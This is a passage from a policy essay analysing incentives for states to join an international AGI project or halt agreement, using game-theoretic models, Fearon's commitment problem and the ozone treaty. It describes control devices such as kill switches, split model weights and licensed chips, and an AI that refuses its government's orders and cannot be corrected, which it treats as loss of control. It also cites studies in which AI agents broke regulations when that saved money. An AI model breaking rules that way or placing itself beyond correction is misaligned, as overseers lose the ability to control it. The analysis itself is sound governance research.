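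The list of major decisions does not include starting or pausing a training run. A policy on responsible scaling would need two-thirds of the votes, and would presumably set the safeguards required as models grow more capable. The United States would control the pace within that policy. A member's votes therefore give it some say over how the project uses AI but less over how quickly the project approaches superintelligence, so joining may do little to reduce p_in.

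The shares might not last either. The draft is an interim arrangement, which a definitive one would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. (The plan also has kill switches and divides the encrypted models among the founders, to guard against an American takeover.)

MacAskill describes all this as unfinished work that he does not plan to continue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but he has become more hesitant, as he writes in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI systems do what people intend. Both would weaken the case for putting governments in charge.

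### What full membership would add

MacAskill argues that other countries would join because, if the United States built AGI alone, they would lose out on control and benefits, and might at worst lose all power. That is a good reason to want the project to exist, but once it exists, a state deciding whether to join has to compare membership with being a non-member in good standing, which already provides most of the benefits.

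Kenya has about 0.7 percent of the world's population. If about 195 countries were in good standing, Kenya would get 0.026 percent of the equity from the equal shares and 0.035 percent from the population shares, or about 0.06 percent in all. India would get about 0.9 percent in the same way. Members receive these free shares too, so the shares don't affect the comparison between joining and staying out.

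To increase its stake, Kenya would have to buy equity. At a fair price, it would gain only whatever the equity earned above the return on other investments. Kenya would also have to provide more than 1 percent of the investment in the project to get a seat on the governing board. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. One percent of that is $10 billion, which is a lot for Kenya to spend to join a board where one member has the majority.

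Suppose that, on the scale of the participation condition, good standing is worth 0.5 to a small state, and membership adds 0.03 from the right to buy frontier chips, 0.01 from its investment and nothing from its few votes. If the chance of losing control is 15 percent whether or not it joins, the benefit effect is 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034. The cost of joining would be lower than the 0.05 assumed before, because good standing already requires the state to give up frontier training, but a cost above 0.034 would still keep it out.

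If a state not in good standing could expect only 0.2, moving into good standing would be worth 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255 to it, which is 7.5 times what full membership would add. On these invented numbers, the plan gives countries a strong reason to refrain from dangerous training but only a weak reason to join.

Some other countries would gain more from membership. A country that wanted to host large data centres would value the right to buy chips more than Kenya would. If the final treaty includes the founders' rule, a founder such as the Netherlands would have one of the nine voices on major decisions, which is worth far more than its equity.

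China could own 23 percent by buying all the equity on sale. That is slightly more than a fifth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that each great power should prefer a fifth of power and resources to a gamble on getting everything. But China's stake would be a share of profits rather than of power. It would need more than ten further percentage points from other voters to block a major decision, and it would not be a founder. Investing would therefore do little to protect a laggard that mainly feared domination.

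### Generosity to outsiders

The incentive to join is weak partly by design. MacAskill wants countries outside the project to benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal its models, race with poor safeguards or threaten a confrontation. He also considers this fairer. But the project cannot use these benefits to attract members, because countries get them without joining.

Members can sometimes offer outsiders in good standing enough to deter a laggard from racing while still leaving it a reason to join. Leaving aside the danger of losing control, suppose that membership gives the laggard benefits worth 0.6 and burdens that subtract 0.05, while racing is worth 0.3. The laggard prefers good standing to racing if outsiders in good standing get more than 0.3, and it prefers membership to good standing if they get less than 0.55. Any offer between these figures achieves both aims.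 If racing were worth 0.57, no offer could, because members would have to give outsiders more than 0.57 to stop the laggard from racing, and it would then have no reason to join.

Raising the value of membership is one solution, but someone has to pay for it. If the members doubled the reserved share of equity to 20 percent by giving up some of their own, outsiders would gain and members would lose, so the gap would shrink.

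A less demanding option for the members would be to attach more duties to good standing. In MacAskill's plan, a country earns its benefits by not training large models and not attacking anyone. The members could also require it to admit inspectors and refuse to host banned laboratories. Because these are the contributions that make small states useful to an agreement, it would then matter much less whether those states formally joined. But they would have most of the duties of membership without a vote, which might reduce the legitimacy that wide participation is meant to give the agreement.

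Sharing benefits also can't deter every threat. A government that steals a model to avoid poverty may stop if it receives a share of the profits. But a government that fears military defeat needs to know that the frontrunner will not attack, and the draft offers only a promise of that.

### Whether outsiders could lose access

These benefits are a reason to join only if members could and would withhold them from outsiders. American companies now sell AI to customers in most countries, and if they kept doing so whether or not a country joined, access would give states little reason to join. The best test of exclusion so far is the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

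The Commerce Department imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The service adds that the sudden loss of the models reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology.

The order arrived at 5.21 pm on a Friday, three days after the models' release, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order covered every foreign national in or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the commerce secretary that they understood the order to impose a worldwide licence requirement. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), questioned the order's legal basis and asked whether other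 developers would be treated the same way. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

Close allies were no better off than anyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access to the model too.

The restrictions ended in a way that favoured Americans. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. Four days later, the company was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for domestic and foreign partners, while Fable 5 was about to return to users worldwide. An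 outsider might therefore expect to keep the general product but wait longer for the version with the most military value.

Some government involvement outlasted the restrictions. In the letter lifting the restrictions on Anthropic's models, the commerce secretary wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners.

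The ban is good evidence that access can disappear overnight, but weaker evidence that a frontrunner would use access to recruit members. The US government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the published accounts mention no demand on any foreign government. The ban also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. Better checks on nationality would reduce that harm by making it easier to exclude only foreigners.

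Suppose an outsider values its future at 0.5 with access to frontier models and 0.2 without, and sees a 30 percent chance of losing access for good. Its v_out is then 0.41. If membership removed that risk, the benefit effect would rise by 0.85 × 0.09, or about 0.077, more than twice what full membership added in the earlier example. A guarantee of access could be the most valuable thing an agreement offers, but only if it bound the frontrunner's government as well as its companies. In the June case, the company wanted to keep serving its customers but had to obey the order.

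### Whether ordinary trade would be enough

Arguably, other countries don't need a share in the project. Forethought argues that access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely, because most of the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs are outside the United States. It also notes that producers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the gains.

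If the same is true of AI, equity in the project matters little. Suppose the project's profits make up a tenth of AI's total value and the rest goes to those who use it. Kenya's free share of 0.06 percent of the profits would be worth 0.006 percent of the total. If Kenyan users got 0.1 percent of the remaining nine-tenths, they would gain 0.09 percent of the total, fifteen times as much. A country like Kenya would care about buying AI cheaply and reliably, and would need a treaty only if it could not do this through trade.

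If the project instead keeps nine-tenths of the value, Kenya's free share would be worth more than its users' gains, at 0.054 percent of the total compared with 0.01 percent. A project could keep that much if it had a monopoly, as Intelsat for AGI is meant to have, because no competitor would force its prices down. A treaty that banned rival developers could therefore make profit sharing necessary by removing the competition that would otherwise spread the benefits.

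Foreign factories and expertise keep their value only until the frontrunner can replace them with AI and robots at home. The plan opens with a much bleaker default outcome, in which American dominance might mean that the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output.

Trade might also protect access better than the June order suggests. Forethought recommends that middle powers adopt AI widely, because the more they use it, the more an AI company would lose by cutting them off. Anthropic said it had released the suspended model to hundreds of millions of people, and the government restored access in less than three weeks. But having that many users did not prevent the order, and a frontrunner that no longer needed foreign revenue would have less reason to reverse such an order.

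## Whether the promises would be kept

A guarantee of access is valuable only if the frontrunner still honours it after building superintelligence. By then it may need nothing more from its partners, and no higher authority will be able to enforce the terms. This is a commitment problem, because the frontrunner has reason to make the promise now but will have no reason to keep it once its power has grown.

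### A state whose power is about to jump

The theory comes from research on war. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should almost always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep it.

In his model, state A is about to become stronger. A would like to promise B permanently generous terms so that B doesn't attack in the meantime. But once A is stronger, it can demand more, and B will have to give way because it is less likely to win a war. B can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

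The argument does not depend on either government having bad intentions. It assumes that both understand each other's aims perfectly and that neither wants the costs of a war. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon doubts, however, that this problem alone caused the First World War.

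Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change in power has to be. Each state can secure something by fighting. Peace avoids the destruction, so it leaves a surplus for the two to divide. If one state's power jumps by more than this surplus, no promise that it would later keep is enough to satisfy the other. For states that care about the future nearly as much as the present, the bargain fails when

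(rise in the chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

where d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys.

Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2) and that two rivals are evenly matched. Each can secure 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by fighting, which leaves a surplus of 0.2 to bargain over. If superintelligence later raises the frontrunner's chance of winning to 95 percent, it will be able to secure 0.76 by fighting. It would then accept no less, so the most it can credibly promise its rival is 0.24, and the rival can get 0.4 by fighting today. No bargain holds, because the amount the frontrunner can secure by fighting rises by 0.36, which is more than the surplus. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to the approach of superintelligence and sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

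Most states could not fight the frontrunner over AI, so for them acting early means staying out of the agreement and keeping whatever leverage they have. They too can expect to receive later only what the frontrunner still wants to give.

In ordinary diplomacy, governments often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon points out that this doesn't work when a breach could eliminate the victim, because the victim couldn't then retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would put the frontrunner's partners in that position.

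### How much trust a small state needs

The participation condition has so far treated v_in, the value of membership, as certain. Now let q be the chance that the frontrunner honours its promise, and let v_breach be what the state has left if it doesn't. For a small state whose membership does not change the risk, joining pays if

(1 − p) × [q × v_in + (1 − q) × v_breach − v_out] > c

where p is the chance of losing control. Solving for q gives

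q > [c / (1 − p) + v_out − v_breach] / (v_in − v_breach)

For the small state, the risk was 0.15, the value outside was 0.5 and the membership cost was 0.05. The table shows how high q must be with these numbers.

| What a breach leaves the state with | Members promise 0.6 | Members promise 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as an outsider | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

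If a breach would leave the state no worse off than an outsider, it should join when it thinks the promise has a better than 59 percent chance of being kept. If membership has reduced its leverage somewhat and a breach would leave it with 0.4, that chance must be better than 79 percent.

A country that hands its chip machines or best engineers to a joint project makes it easier for the frontrunner to ignore that country later. *Law-Following AI 3* notes that Ukraine lost leverage in a similar way when it surrendered the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in exchange for security assurances, which Russia later violated. Finland refused to make such a concession in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to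 a war that, in Fearon's account, both sides had wanted to avoid.

A larger promise lowers the q that a state needs, as the right-hand column shows. But it may also lower the q that the state can expect, because the frontrunner would save more by breaking the promise. A government should therefore be wary of an offer that looks generous mainly because the payment comes late.

A supplier needs less trust to join if its membership makes the world safer. In the earlier example, cutting the risk from 15 to 13 percent gained it 0.11, whether or not anyone shared benefits. With that gain, it would need a q of only about 0.16 if a breach left it with 0.4, but about 0.58 if it had given up most of its leverage and a breach left it with 0.2. The safety gain has to be real, though, and in a halt agreement that also depends on the frontrunner keeping its word.

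### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

The best time to agree on sharing the benefits may be while several states still think they could lose the race to superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this as a choice behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. The United States and China could each promise that, if it won, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

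The argument relies on a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of wealth or power adds less satisfaction than the last. If utility is the square root of the share received, for example, a guaranteed 20 percent of everything is worth √0.2, or about 0.45. That is more than twice the value of a 20 percent chance of everything, which is 0.2 × √1 = 0.2.

The favourite gains too. Its 80 percent chance of everything has a value of 0.8, the same as a certain share of 64 percent, because √0.64 = 0.8. It should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 64 percent, and the laggard should accept any above 4 percent.

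| Favourite's chance of winning | Laggard's share that both would accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 80% | 4% to 36% |
| 95% | 0.3% to 9.7% |
| 99% | 0.01% to 2% |
| 100% | None |

The favourite has less need to insure against losing as its chance of winning rises, and none if it is certain to win. The range of deals it would accept therefore shrinks. With this function, it stops being willing to guarantee the laggard 20 percent once its own chance of winning passes about 89 percent.

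More cautious governments would have more room to reach a deal. Economists measure caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0.5 for a square-root utility function. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites US federal guidelines that assume 1.4. Anyone that cautious would refuse any gamble that could leave them with nothing. But those guidelines describe ordinary people's attitude to money, and a government that wants to dominate may value the last fifth of world power as much as the first. If it does, the favourite demands its full 80 percent, and the only remaining reason to make a deal is to avoid the dangers of the race.

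Even if both sides sincerely want a deal, the winner may not keep it after winning. The paper calls it very challenging to make such promises credible. Suppose the laggard gives up its 20 percent chance of winning and relies on the frontrunner to hand over a fifth of the gains. The laggard values that share at about 0.45, where winning everything is worth 1, and gets nothing if the frontrunner breaks its promise. The deal then beats racing only if q, the probability that the frontrunner keeps its promise, is above 0.2 / 0.45, or about 0.45.

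Under the same concave function, however, a winner that gives away a fifth of everything still has √0.8, or 89 percent, of the satisfaction of keeping it all. If superintelligence makes the total enormous, the winner would give up little satisfaction by sharing wealth as promised, and concern for its reputation or pressure from its own voters might be enough to make it do so. Power is harder to share without a real sacrifice, because giving another state real power means letting it block things the winner wants to do.

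### Giving partners a hold over the frontrunner

Fearon mentions that one way a rising state can escape the commitment problem is to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, so that its rivals have less to fear. European powers used to do something like this when a state that gained territory let the others gain some as compensation. Several proposals for AI would similarly give partners some control over the frontrunner's machines, models or money while it still needs their cooperation.

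The simplest way to hold the United States to its promises is to build data centres in several countries. In MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, the United States would host half of the computing power and other founding members the rest. If the United States broke its promises, the other hosts could seize the machines or cut their electricity. But eight hosts would have only about 6 percent each on average, so they would need to act together, and the United States would still have its half. It could also build more at home before breaking the agreement. Forethought points out that AI companies might welcome foreign data centres, because these would give them more bargaining power against their own government.

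Allies would have a stronger threat if they held kill switches that could destroy American data centres. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions a variant that puts the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. Under MacAskill's plan, the leader of any of the nine founding countries could use the switches on the project's data centres, so even New Zealand could threaten the whole project.

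The same feature makes the switches dangerous. If each of nine governments had a 1 percent chance a year of using them by mistake or for blackmail, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 9 percent a year. MacAskill thinks the United States plausibly wouldn't accept this, and describes a milder version from Lukas Finnveden in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. An accident would then do less damage, but a country with 2 percent of the chips could threaten only 2 percent of the project.

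A partner must also be willing to use its switch. If the frontrunner has cut it off completely, the partner loses little by destroying the machines, apart from any retaliation. The partner has much more to lose if the frontrunner only slows its service or keeps the best military systems for itself. A frontrunner that had secretly copied its models to other machines could ignore the threat.

Aarne and Petrie propose a less destructive source of the same leverage. They describe special AI chips that could need an operating licence, which would let each bloc disable much of the others' computing power. Lagging states could use this to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology. The chips could also enforce common rules that change only when all or most members sign the new version.

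No member could leave such rules quickly. Even a state able to make its own chips would need time to return to producing unrestricted ones, which would give the others a chance to respond. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no bloc can make the chips alone. A secret stockpile or hidden flaws in the chips would defeat the scheme, and suspicious governments might insist on designing the hardware together from scratch.

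### Splitting and sharing the models

Partners could also control the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. MacAskill suggests dividing the encrypted weights among the founders with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together, while fewer learn nothing. For example, if any two holders should be able to recover the secret, it can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can then work out the line and find the secret, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

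If the model's weights were split among the founders, a thief or a disloyal government would need several founders' pieces to start the model. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because the machines that run it need usable weights and whoever controls those machines might copy them. The frontrunner's engineers would also still know how to train another model, and splitting the current model's weights would give partners no control over its replacement.

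Aarne and Petrie describe almost the reverse arrangement, in which the developer would send the whole model to partners' secure chips in a form it could not take back. Partners could use the model privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. They would still have the model if the frontrunner broke later promises, though the arrangement would not stop it from breaking them.

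For a small state, that can matter more than a higher q. Suppose the models it has already received would leave it with 0.55 after a breach. With a promise of 0.6, it then needs a q of only 0.18 instead of 0.59. The state doesn't have to trust the frontrunner for a model it already has, but that model would become outdated as the frontrunner moved ahead. Security would also have to be excellent, since Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising a single chip might be enough to steal a model.

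### Money and supplies

Equity binds a winner only as far as the winner respects property rights. Countries that owned shares in MacAskill's project, or in AI companies as Forethought suggests, would have a legal claim to their profits, but they would probably have to pursue it in the winner's courts or ask the winner to obey an international ruling.

The project could also avoid paying without openly taking anyone's shares. *Law-Following AI 3* describes two companies that agree to split their profits from AGI. One of them builds an AI agent to make its shareholders richer. The agent creates a second agent, which earns money elsewhere and pays the shareholders directly, so the profits never appear in the company's accounts. The first agent might also corrupt the courts that hear the dispute. The article proposes that both sides use only AI agents that follow the law, and let a neutral inspector,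 bound to secrecy, examine them. Neither side could use superior AI in a legal dispute unless the other had equal access to it.

Continued dependence on suppliers is the only one of these devices that already exists. MacAskill writes that if the United States insisted on going alone, other countries could threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines or sell them to China, to stop their citizens from working on American projects, and to close their markets to American AI. He adds that these threats might not need to be very believable if the countries asked for little, which he says was the case when governments created Intelsat.

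The threat of losing supplies restrains the frontrunner only while the loss would hurt it, and the frontrunner could shorten that period by stockpiling chips or using superintelligence to build its own factories. The frontrunner's dependence also protects suppliers more than it protects other members. A country that sells nothing the frontrunner needs would have to persuade the Netherlands or Japan to risk its own trade on that country's behalf.

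### A superintelligence that refuses

All these devices weaken if the frontrunner can eventually do without its partners or overpower them. Forethought therefore suggests building the restraint into the superintelligence. The system would refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, even if the American government ordered it to. Under this arrangement, the United States could still grow much richer than everyone else. A more ambitious version would also make the system guarantee equal access to frontier AI.

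In the optimistic case, this means the United States gives up only the ability to conquer countries that it doesn't want to conquer anyway. In return, those countries cooperate economically and leave its data centres alone. MacAskill's draft treaty has a more modest rule of the same kind, which would prevent the project's AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose a more general method in *Treaty-Following AI*. States would design their AI agents to obey instructions except where an action would breach a chosen treaty. If a government relied on AI to run its economy or armed forces, its own agents would refuse to help it cheat, so the treaty would partly enforce itself. The paper covers agents that states deploy but not those of private companies, which is a large gap when companies build the frontier models.

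Current AI systems do not follow rules reliably enough to be trusted to keep a treaty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants and found that they often broke environmental regulations when doing so saved money or when they were under social pressure. Telling a model the penalty could make violations more likely, because it might treat the fine as a cost worth paying. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* found that agents mostly went ahead even when their developers' own policies could be read as forbidding the action. Neither study tested a model trained to put a treaty above its owner's orders, so better training might help a great deal.

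Forethought's own, deeper objection to reliable refusal is that the restraint binds the United States only if the country cannot undo it by any means, including retraining the system, switching it off, replacing it with a stronger one, changing the law or bombing the data centres. The government would have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently, which Americans might well consider insane.

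Such a system would also fit the definition of loss of control, even if it behaved exactly as the treaty intended. Nobody could correct a mistake its designers had made. In the small state's case, suppose the device raised q from 0.5 to 1, and a breach would have left the state with 0.5. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 5, raising the chance of one by less than one percentage point would cancel the whole gain.

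Checking the promise would be just as difficult. Inspectors could examine how developers trained the system and test whether it refused forbidden orders. They would also have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the system later. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. It expects governments to hand over control gradually in practice, with no clear point after which they could not take it back. As long as the frontrunner could take back control, it could still break its promise.

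Allies can ask for weaker assurances in the meantime. Forethought suggests they demand to see the instructions governing powerful AI in the US government and press for military AI that obeys international law. These assurances would help allies notice a change of policy but would not prevent one.

### Who would hold these protections

The devices could fail together, so using several helps less than their separate odds suggest. If three devices each had an even chance of holding and failed independently, at least one would hold 87.5 percent of the time. But a frontrunner that secretly built new data centres and trained a new model there could escape the switches, the licences and the split weights at once. The chance that at least one device holds might then be little better than that of the best device alone.

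In MacAskill's plan, only the founding members get the kill switches and the pieces of the encrypted models, so a state that joined later would have to rely on a founder to act for it. If Kenya joined and the United States then stopped serving it, a founder such as the Netherlands would be unlikely to destroy a data centre in response.

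## Penalties for staying out and how a coalition grows

A state that doubts the frontrunner's promises may still join if the members penalize it for staying out. Penalties require less trust than benefits because members can impose them immediately, and they don't depend on members keeping their word after someone has built superintelligence.

Let T be the cost of the penalties to a state outside the agreement. It lowers the value of staying out just as c lowers the value of joining, so joining pays if

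(p_out − p_in) × (v_out + L) + (1 − p_in) × (v_in − v_out) + T > c

(This assumes that the penalties hurt before anyone knows whether humans will keep control.)

A small penalty can persuade a state that is already close to joining. The small state that considered full membership of MacAskill's project would gain 0.034 by joining but lose 0.05, so a penalty above 0.016 would bring it in. The laggard that expected only a mild loss from a catastrophe would need a penalty above 0.11. A penalty above 0.077 would also bring in the supplier whose machines speed up the frontrunner, even though its membership makes everyone, including itself, less safe. Members can use penalties to recruit for a reckless joint project as easily as for a careful halt.

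### Why the penalty grows with the coalition

A state outside the agreement would lose little if only Moldova refused to trade with it, but it would lose many of its customers and suppliers if half the world's economy did. Each new member therefore makes staying out more costly for the remaining states, and beyond a certain size the coalition can grow without further persuasion.

In the earlier example with 20 equal states, each state that holds back loses 1 and gives every state 0.3, and free riding kept the coalition at four. Now suppose that the treaty obliges members to hold back however few they are, and that each member also stops trading with outsiders, which takes 0.1 from every outsider. In the last column, each member also loses 0.05 for each outsider it cuts off.

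| Other states that are members | Staying out gives | Joining gives, if penalties cost members nothing | Joining gives, if penalties cost members too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −1.65 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.55 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 5 | 5 |

If penalties cost the members nothing, the tipping point is seven members. An outsider does better to stay out of a smaller coalition but gains by joining a larger one. Each state that joins then strengthens the case for the next, so either no state joins or all of them do. If members lose trade by penalizing outsiders, the tipping point rises to eleven, because a small coalition has many outsiders to cut off.

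The first states to join do worst. A state that joined four others would have a payoff of −0.25, which is worse than if nobody had signed. Governments that all want the treaty might therefore wait indefinitely for one another to join.

An entry threshold removes this danger. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when 13 states have ratified it. Until then, signatories neither hold back nor cut off trade, so signing early imposes no duties. The thirteenth state to ratify raises its payoff from 0 to 2.55. After that, any member that left would drop from 2.55 to 2.4, and the remaining seven states would gain by joining. A state gains nothing by waiting outside, because the treaty provides no safety before it takes effect and outsiders face a penalty afterwards.

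The threshold has to be above the tipping point. If the treaty took effect with eight members, each would get 0.8, which is better than no treaty. But a ninth state would get 1.6 outside and 1.15 inside, so the coalition would stop growing. The right threshold is easy to calculate in this example, but real governments differ in how much they trade with one another and how much they fear superintelligence, and nobody knows where the tipping point for an AI agreement would be.

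### The ozone treaty

Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade in this way. They agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. They also agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and stop buying products containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out stood to lose suppliers and customers, and more of them with each country that joined.

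South Korea, the usual example, first expanded its own CFC production, then joined in 1992, when its manufacturers risked losing important export markets. The treaty also could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The first members therefore knew that the trade bans would cover most of the market from the start.

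Every member of the United Nations has since joined, but the trade bans were not the only reason. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. In 1990 the richer members agreed to pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined only after that. So few countries stayed out that members seldom had to carry out the bans, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the threat from other causes.

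AI most resembles CFCs in its supply chain. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few make its advanced chips, so members can track the product and stop its sale. The CFC trade bans also protected members' own companies from competitors that ignored the rules. The MIRI Technical Governance Team sees a need for the same protection in AI. Companies outside an agreement could sell AI services more cheaply because they would spend less on safety, and companies in countries considering the agreement would then lobby against joining. The team therefore recommends that members ban imports of AI services developed outside the agreement.

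Most of the differences between ozone and AI make AI the harder problem. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of gas released, so a small country that kept its old refrigerators did little damage, whereas a single project outside an AI agreement could cause a catastrophe. A country might also hope to dominate the world by building superintelligence, which it could not hope to do by making more CFCs. Industry had substitutes for CFCs, but a government that wants the military advantages of superintelligence has no safe substitute yet.

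### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus tested a more general penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and simulated tariffs from 0 to 10 percent and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, looking for groups that no region would want to leave or join.

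Without a tariff, he found no stable club that achieved much. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in most or all of the regions. At $50, a tariff of about 5 percent achieved most of what full cooperation could. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region.

Small penalties can thus hold a large coalition together if the duties are also small. An agreement on testing models and reporting accidents would be like the club with a low carbon price, and modest penalties might be enough. A halt would require a state that could race to build superintelligence to give up far more. A country such as Moldova would give up little by halting, so a light penalty could persuade it to join while having little effect on China.

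A small tariff of the kind Nordhaus proposed can benefit the countries that impose it, because a group that taxes its imports can push down the price it pays foreign sellers. A chip ban has no such benefit, since members that refuse to sell chips lose the sale. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. A superpower under pressure to give up its AI programme would almost certainly retaliate.

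Large economies that sell most of their output at home also suffer less from tariffs than small ones that depend on trade, so the states whose restraint matters most are among the hardest to hurt with penalties.

### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI's November 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoids that difficulty by including both leading powers from the start. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. This would give the two leaders some time to recruit the other countries they need.

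Members would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, which is slightly less than developers used for some models near the frontier in 2025. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would also move every cluster of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into facilities they had declared to the agreement's technical body. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members could keep using existing models, and would normally get permission to buy chips to run them.

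Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make chips. If an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and refuse visas. They could then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its facilities.

An ordinary penalty such as a tariff only makes racing to build superintelligence less attractive to a state outside the agreement, but refusing to sell it chips can prevent it from racing. The refusal also penalizes states that could not race anyway, since they want chips to run hospitals and businesses.

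That penalty may be lighter than it looks, because the draft lets outsiders rent chips located in member states, under supervision. Members could ban this too. Suppose a small state values its future at 0.5 as a member, 0.45 as an outsider that can rent, and 0.2 as an outsider with no access. If the chance of losing control is 15 percent in every case, the benefit effect of joining is 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 with renting allowed, which is less than the 0.05 the state gives up by joining. With renting banned, the benefit effect is 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255, so the state joins. But a ban would also cut off harmless supervised uses.

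Some of the terms make it easier for small states to join. The United States and China would pay the regular budget as the only initial members of the agreement's governing Executive Council. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants members' computing clusters to be available for socially useful work and richer members to help poorer ones with costs. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for nuclear material, which would avoid the dispute over its status.

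Other terms make membership less attractive. Council members could amend the agreement by consensus without asking anyone else. A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. The withdrawal terms would keep members from building up chips and then leaving to race. They would also make it almost impossible for a chipmaking state such as Taiwan or South Korea to leave without destroying a major industry, so such a state should think of joining as permanent.

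The penalties would also work better against outsiders than against the two leaders. An urgent inspection of a suspicious site requires the consent of the whole Council, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and could act alone against the other in an emergency. But a smaller member worried about the frontrunner could only raise its concern and hope that the other leader shared it.

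### Whether the two leaders would start

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Those governments joined because they shared a threat, and no one had to penalise them for staying out. MIRI acknowledges that the threat from superintelligence is less clear than an invading army and does not come from a hostile state outside the alliance. It also acknowledges that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree. Still, the comparison suggests that penalties would be mainly useful against governments less frightened than the coalition's founders.

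The plan also outlines a gentler start, in which the two powers might first issue a joint declaration, then exchange information about data centres and notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* favours a similar path and points to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with narrow, practical measures and built on them. Countries join such arrangements mainly because they are useful. Usefulness attracts members well while the duties are light, but less well once the agreement requires a lagging state to give up something it badly wants to keep.

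### A coalition of middle powers

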